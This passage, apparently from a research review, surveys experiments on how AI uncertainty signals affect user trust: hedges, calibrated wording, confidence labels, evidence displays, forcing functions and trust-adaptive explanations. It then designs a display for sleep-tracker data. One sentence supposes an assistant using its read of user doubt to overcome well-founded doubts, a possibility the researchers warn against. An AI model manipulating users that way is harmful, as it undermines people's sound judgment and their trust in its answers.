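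An exploratory analysis compared hedged and plain answers within the two groups that saw both.

| Type of hedge | The AI's answer | People agreed when it was plain | People agreed when it was hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | Right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First-person | Wrong | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal | Right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Impersonal | Wrong | 67.2% | 52.0% |

Both kinds of hedge reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones, even though the hedges were random and contained no information about which answers were wrong. The hedges likely prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people said they had relied partly on their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones.

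By these estimates, a first-person hedge added at random improves people's accuracy only if the assistant is wrong on more than about 26% of questions, and an impersonal hedge only if it is wrong on more than about 43%. An assistant that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong could help at much lower error rates.

People spent about 11 seconds longer on a question when the answer had a first-person hedge and about 23 seconds longer when it had an impersonal one, though only the second difference was significant. The extra time is modest for a medical question, which already took them about two minutes.

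Hedging may hurt the company more than the user. First-person hedges barely changed how people judged the system's ability and honesty, but lowered their willingness to use it from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. A company that judges a design by how often people come back might drop a hedge that helps users answer correctly.

Of the 186 participants who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer that particular question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding blame, and someone who sees a hedge as legal caution has little reason to check anything.

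### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues studied the effect of informative hedges. Their two main experiments had 301 participants, who each read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance each answer was right. In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual way. In the second, the researchers had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of how confident the models were.

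The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers. For example, they kept ratings of an unsure explanation only if the model had given its answer a low probability. The table shows expected calibration error (lower is better) and discrimination, measured by AUC (higher is better).

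| Model | Calibration error, usual wording | Calibration error, matched wording | AUC, usual wording | AUC, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matched wording improved both measures for all three models. The models' confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, so the wording conveyed much, but not all, of the information about accuracy in the models' confidence.

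These figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because the researchers chose the cutoffs between "unsure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUC 0.649, still better than with the usual wording. Also, no participant used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence. People who did might learn to take its hedges more seriously, or they might start to treat an answer without a hedge as guaranteed.

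Matched wording helped participants tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but it did not make their own answers more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, which they answered after reading the model's response. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but seldom knew a better one. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people could look things up, which may be why hedges helped them. A hedge about someone's sleep would also need to come with something they can check, such as the watch's records.

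Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) than in answers with short ones (24 to 34 words). They were least confident when the model gave only its answer and its level of confidence. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and confidence.

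Using a model's confidence to choose the wording could fail with personal records, because some errors happen before the model receives the data. High confidence that the model averaged a watch's readings correctly may be justified, even though the watch misread several nights and missed others. The assistant would need a separate check for gaps and faults in the records.

### Confidence labels and source icons

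Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested simpler signals on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. One wrong answer advised watering a snake plant every day.

Some people saw no signal. Others saw a label or speech bubble stating high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), or icons for sources. A final group saw the icons plus a sentence about how much the sources agreed. In the low-confidence version for the drug question, the sentence was "However, not all the sources I checked agree on this information". The researchers paired both high and low confidence with right and wrong answers, so the signals did not indicate whether an answer was right.

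Among people who saw a statement of confidence, perceived accuracy averaged 3.77 out of 5 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. There was no sign that the signals changed belief differently for right and wrong answers. People also rated right answers about 0.15 points above wrong ones. If high confidence had always accompanied right answers and low confidence wrong ones, the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers should have been about 0.3 points. Accurate labels would therefore have helped people tell them apart, but 0.3 points is still a small difference on a five-point scale.

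Participants saw only one answer, so they could not learn whether the signal was reliable. People also disagree about what confidence means. Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of it that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". A high-confidence label could stop this person from catching an error.

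After correction for multiple comparisons, no display differed significantly from another, or from no display, in perceived accuracy. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the displays stopped affecting their trust, which then depended almost entirely on whether the answer was correct.

Several of the researchers worked at Meta, and the screenshots showed a chatbot on a phone, as many users would see it. But participants had to study the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice a small label in everyday use, or how much of their time it would take.

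### Laying out the evidence

*PaperTrail* tested a much more detailed display with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. They were asked to improve two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on research papers about Mars exploration, and could ask a chatbot questions about the papers. For one draft, an ordinary interface linked the chatbot's sentences to passages in the papers. For the other, the PaperTrail interface split the chatbot's answers and the papers into separate claims and matched them. It marked supported claims, listed relevant claims that the answer left out, and showed on a bar how many of the relevant claims the answer covered.

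People trusted the language model significantly less with PaperTrail than with ordinary citations, averaging 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft's wording people kept, with 1 meaning they changed nothing. Reliance was about the same, at 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations, a difference that could easily be chance.

It is unclear whether participants should have kept less. Nobody scored the finished texts for accuracy, and participants rated their trust in the model as a whole, not in its right and wrong claims separately. The lower trust could reflect better judgment or just irritation. With 26 people, the study could also have missed a moderate change in reliance.

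Time pressure probably kept people from acting on their doubts. The researchers advised them to spend about 20 minutes on each task with either interface, so time spent on the extra evidence left less time for editing. More than half mentioned the time limit, and one wrote that they "depended on the AI more" because of it. The system was also slow to respond. People rated PaperTrail less usable, and one found it cluttered on a small laptop screen.

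With ordinary citations, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its draft (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was 0.06. Perhaps people using PaperTrail were judging each claim by its evidence instead of by their general opinion of the model. They may equally have run out of time, regardless of how much they trusted the model.

### Making people think first

Before chatbots became common, researchers had already tried to reduce overreliance by interrupting quick decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Three other versions made them think first:

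- People had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- People had to make their own choice, then see the suggestion and decide whether to change their mind.
- People had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary versions and 48% in the versions that made them think. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time in the ordinary versions and 27% in the others. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the versions that made people think undid less than half of the harm.

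Overall accuracy barely changed, at 56% in the ordinary versions and 57% in the versions with interruptions. Since the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, people must have done roughly five points worse when it was right. The interruptions met the standard of affecting wrong answers more than right ones, but the gains and losses almost canceled out.

The results were also weaker on a stricter measure, which required the best replacement as well as the right ingredient. On that measure, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a drop that was not significant.

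The three versions' results did not differ significantly, so making people wait 30 seconds per question had no detectable advantage over a button that takes a second to press. People tended to resist the AI's errors best with the versions they liked and trusted least. Those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than those who don't.

### Responding to the user's trust

Interruptions might bother users less if they appeared only when users trusted the AI too much. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Each participant worked through 30 problems and rated their trust in the AI after each one. When the rating was above 8 out of 10, the AI's next answer came with reasons it might be wrong. When it was below 5, the next answer came with reasons in its favor.

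For highly trusting users, reasons for doubt reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task and the AI, and made final decisions 8% to 20% more accurate. For distrustful users, supporting reasons reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%. These figures cover only problems where the AI disagreed with the person's first answer, so the effect on all decisions would be smaller.

The same reasons for doubt were less useful when they came with every answer, possibly because people stop reading a warning that is always there. When the AI was overconfident, showing the reasons every time led highly trusting users to make worse decisions than showing none.

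Most of these experiments used a simulated AI, but one used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each group.

| Outcome | Ordinary answers | Answers that responded to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highly trusting users accepted wrong answers | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Distrustful users rejected right answers | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Decision accuracy when trust was high or low | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The groups were small, but a signal that leads people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones is better than one that only makes them cautious.

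In the simulated experiments, people who saw supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so part of the benefit might have come from the delay. When the researchers tested delays alone, a ten-second pause after the AI's answer reduced overreliance in highly trusting users. But a ten-second message that the AI was thinking, shown before its answer, did not make distrustful users more willing to accept right answers, so a delay alone seems unlikely to explain why supporting reasons worked.

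This design would be hard to use in a product because few users would rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from earlier events in the session, such as how often the AI had been right, but their best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with the trust people reported. Participants also learned the correct answer after each problem, which helped them adjust their trust, but someone who asks an AI why they are tired usually isn't told the correct answer afterward.

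High trust can also be deserved. A user who has found an assistant reliable on appointment times doesn't need reasons to doubt the next time it gives. And a system that can tell when its user is doubtful could try to overcome doubts that are well founded. The researchers warn against this kind of manipulation.

### What current assistants show

The Gmail and Photos icons in Google's answers and the source list in ChatGPT mainly show where an answer came from. ChatGPT's list can be incomplete, so ChatGPT may have used a record that isn't on it.

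An icon that links to the source is enough for checking a license plate number, which the user can read off the photo, but it is much less useful for checking a trend, because the user can't tell from one night's sleep record how many other nights are missing.

None of the experiments above tested either company's display. The source icons that Warren and colleagues tested look the most similar, but they stood for outside sources, and participants could not open them.

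### A display for 41 of 90 nights

Suppose someone changed jobs on October 1 and asks in mid-November whether they have slept worse since. The assistant looks at 90 nights, 45 before the change and 45 after, but the watch recorded only 41 of them. A simple display might read, "Based on your data, your new job is making you sleep 35 minutes less a night."

A fuller display would separate what the watch recorded from what the assistant inferred, and would include the gaps.

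| Element | What the user would see | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded facts | "You slept an average of 7 hours 5 minutes before October 1 and 6 hours 30 minutes after." | *PaperTrail* marked supported claims, but only as part of a larger display |
| Coverage | "Your watch recorded 30 of the 45 nights before October 1 and 11 of the 45 after." | The coverage bar in *PaperTrail*, which nobody tested separately |
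| Dates | "The last recorded night was October 20." | None of the experiments above |
| Conflicting records | "On three of the 11 later nights, your sleep diary has an hour more sleep than the watch." | The sentence about disagreeing sources in the experiment by Warren and colleagues |
| Inference | "I'm not sure, but the new job may be the reason." | First-person hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues |

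The hedge is the only element with good evidence that it improves people's decisions, and that evidence comes from medical questions, not personal records. The sentence about disagreeing sources was one of several signals that slightly lowered belief in both right and wrong answers. The rest of the display is extrapolation, as is the idea that these elements would work well together.

They are still worth showing, because each could change the conclusion. If this person's sleep typically varies by about 75 minutes from night to night, the 35-minute drop in the recorded nights has a margin of error of about 53 minutes. The person might be sleeping anywhere from 88 minutes less than before to 18 minutes more. With all 90 nights recorded, the margin would be about 31 minutes, and a 35-minute drop would be fairly convincing.

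The missing nights may also differ from the recorded ones. If the person slept as long as before on the 34 later nights the watch missed, the average drop since October 1 would be only about nine minutes. The total of 41 nights would hide this problem because most of those nights came before the change.

The date of the last recorded night shows that the later readings all come from the first 20 days in the new job, so they can't show whether the person's sleep has since recovered. If the diary is right about the three nights where it conflicts with the records, the drop shrinks from 35 minutes to about 19. Even perfect records would not show that the job caused the drop, because the person might also have had a cold or a noisy new neighbor.

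A coverage figure could meet the standard for a good signal because it varies with the quality of the evidence, unlike the words "based on your data", which can appear whether an answer rests on 11 nights or 45. Suppose 70% of an assistant's answers are right, and that coverage is poor for 60% of its wrong answers but only 20% of its right ones. By Bayes' rule, users should then put the chance that an answer is right at 44% when coverage is poor and 82% when it is good.

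The fuller display could also backfire. Its 55 extra words would take about 14 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot errors, so some users might skim the caveats and be impressed by how thorough the answer looks. Good coverage could mislead people as well. Someone who reads that the watch recorded all 90 nights might become surer that the job is to blame, although complete records are weak evidence about the cause.

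Hiding the details behind a button would save space, but users who rarely open sources probably wouldn't press it often. It may be better to put the most important limit in the answer itself: "On the 11 nights your watch recorded since October 1, you slept 35 minutes less than before." This sentence is one word longer than the simple display and leaves out the unsupported claim about the job.

Researchers could compare this sentence with "based on your data" by showing both to people with their own records, some nearly complete and some with large gaps. If the sentence works as intended, it should lower belief in the answer when the gaps are large and leave it about the same when the records are nearly complete. If belief falls equally in both cases, the sentence is only a general warning.
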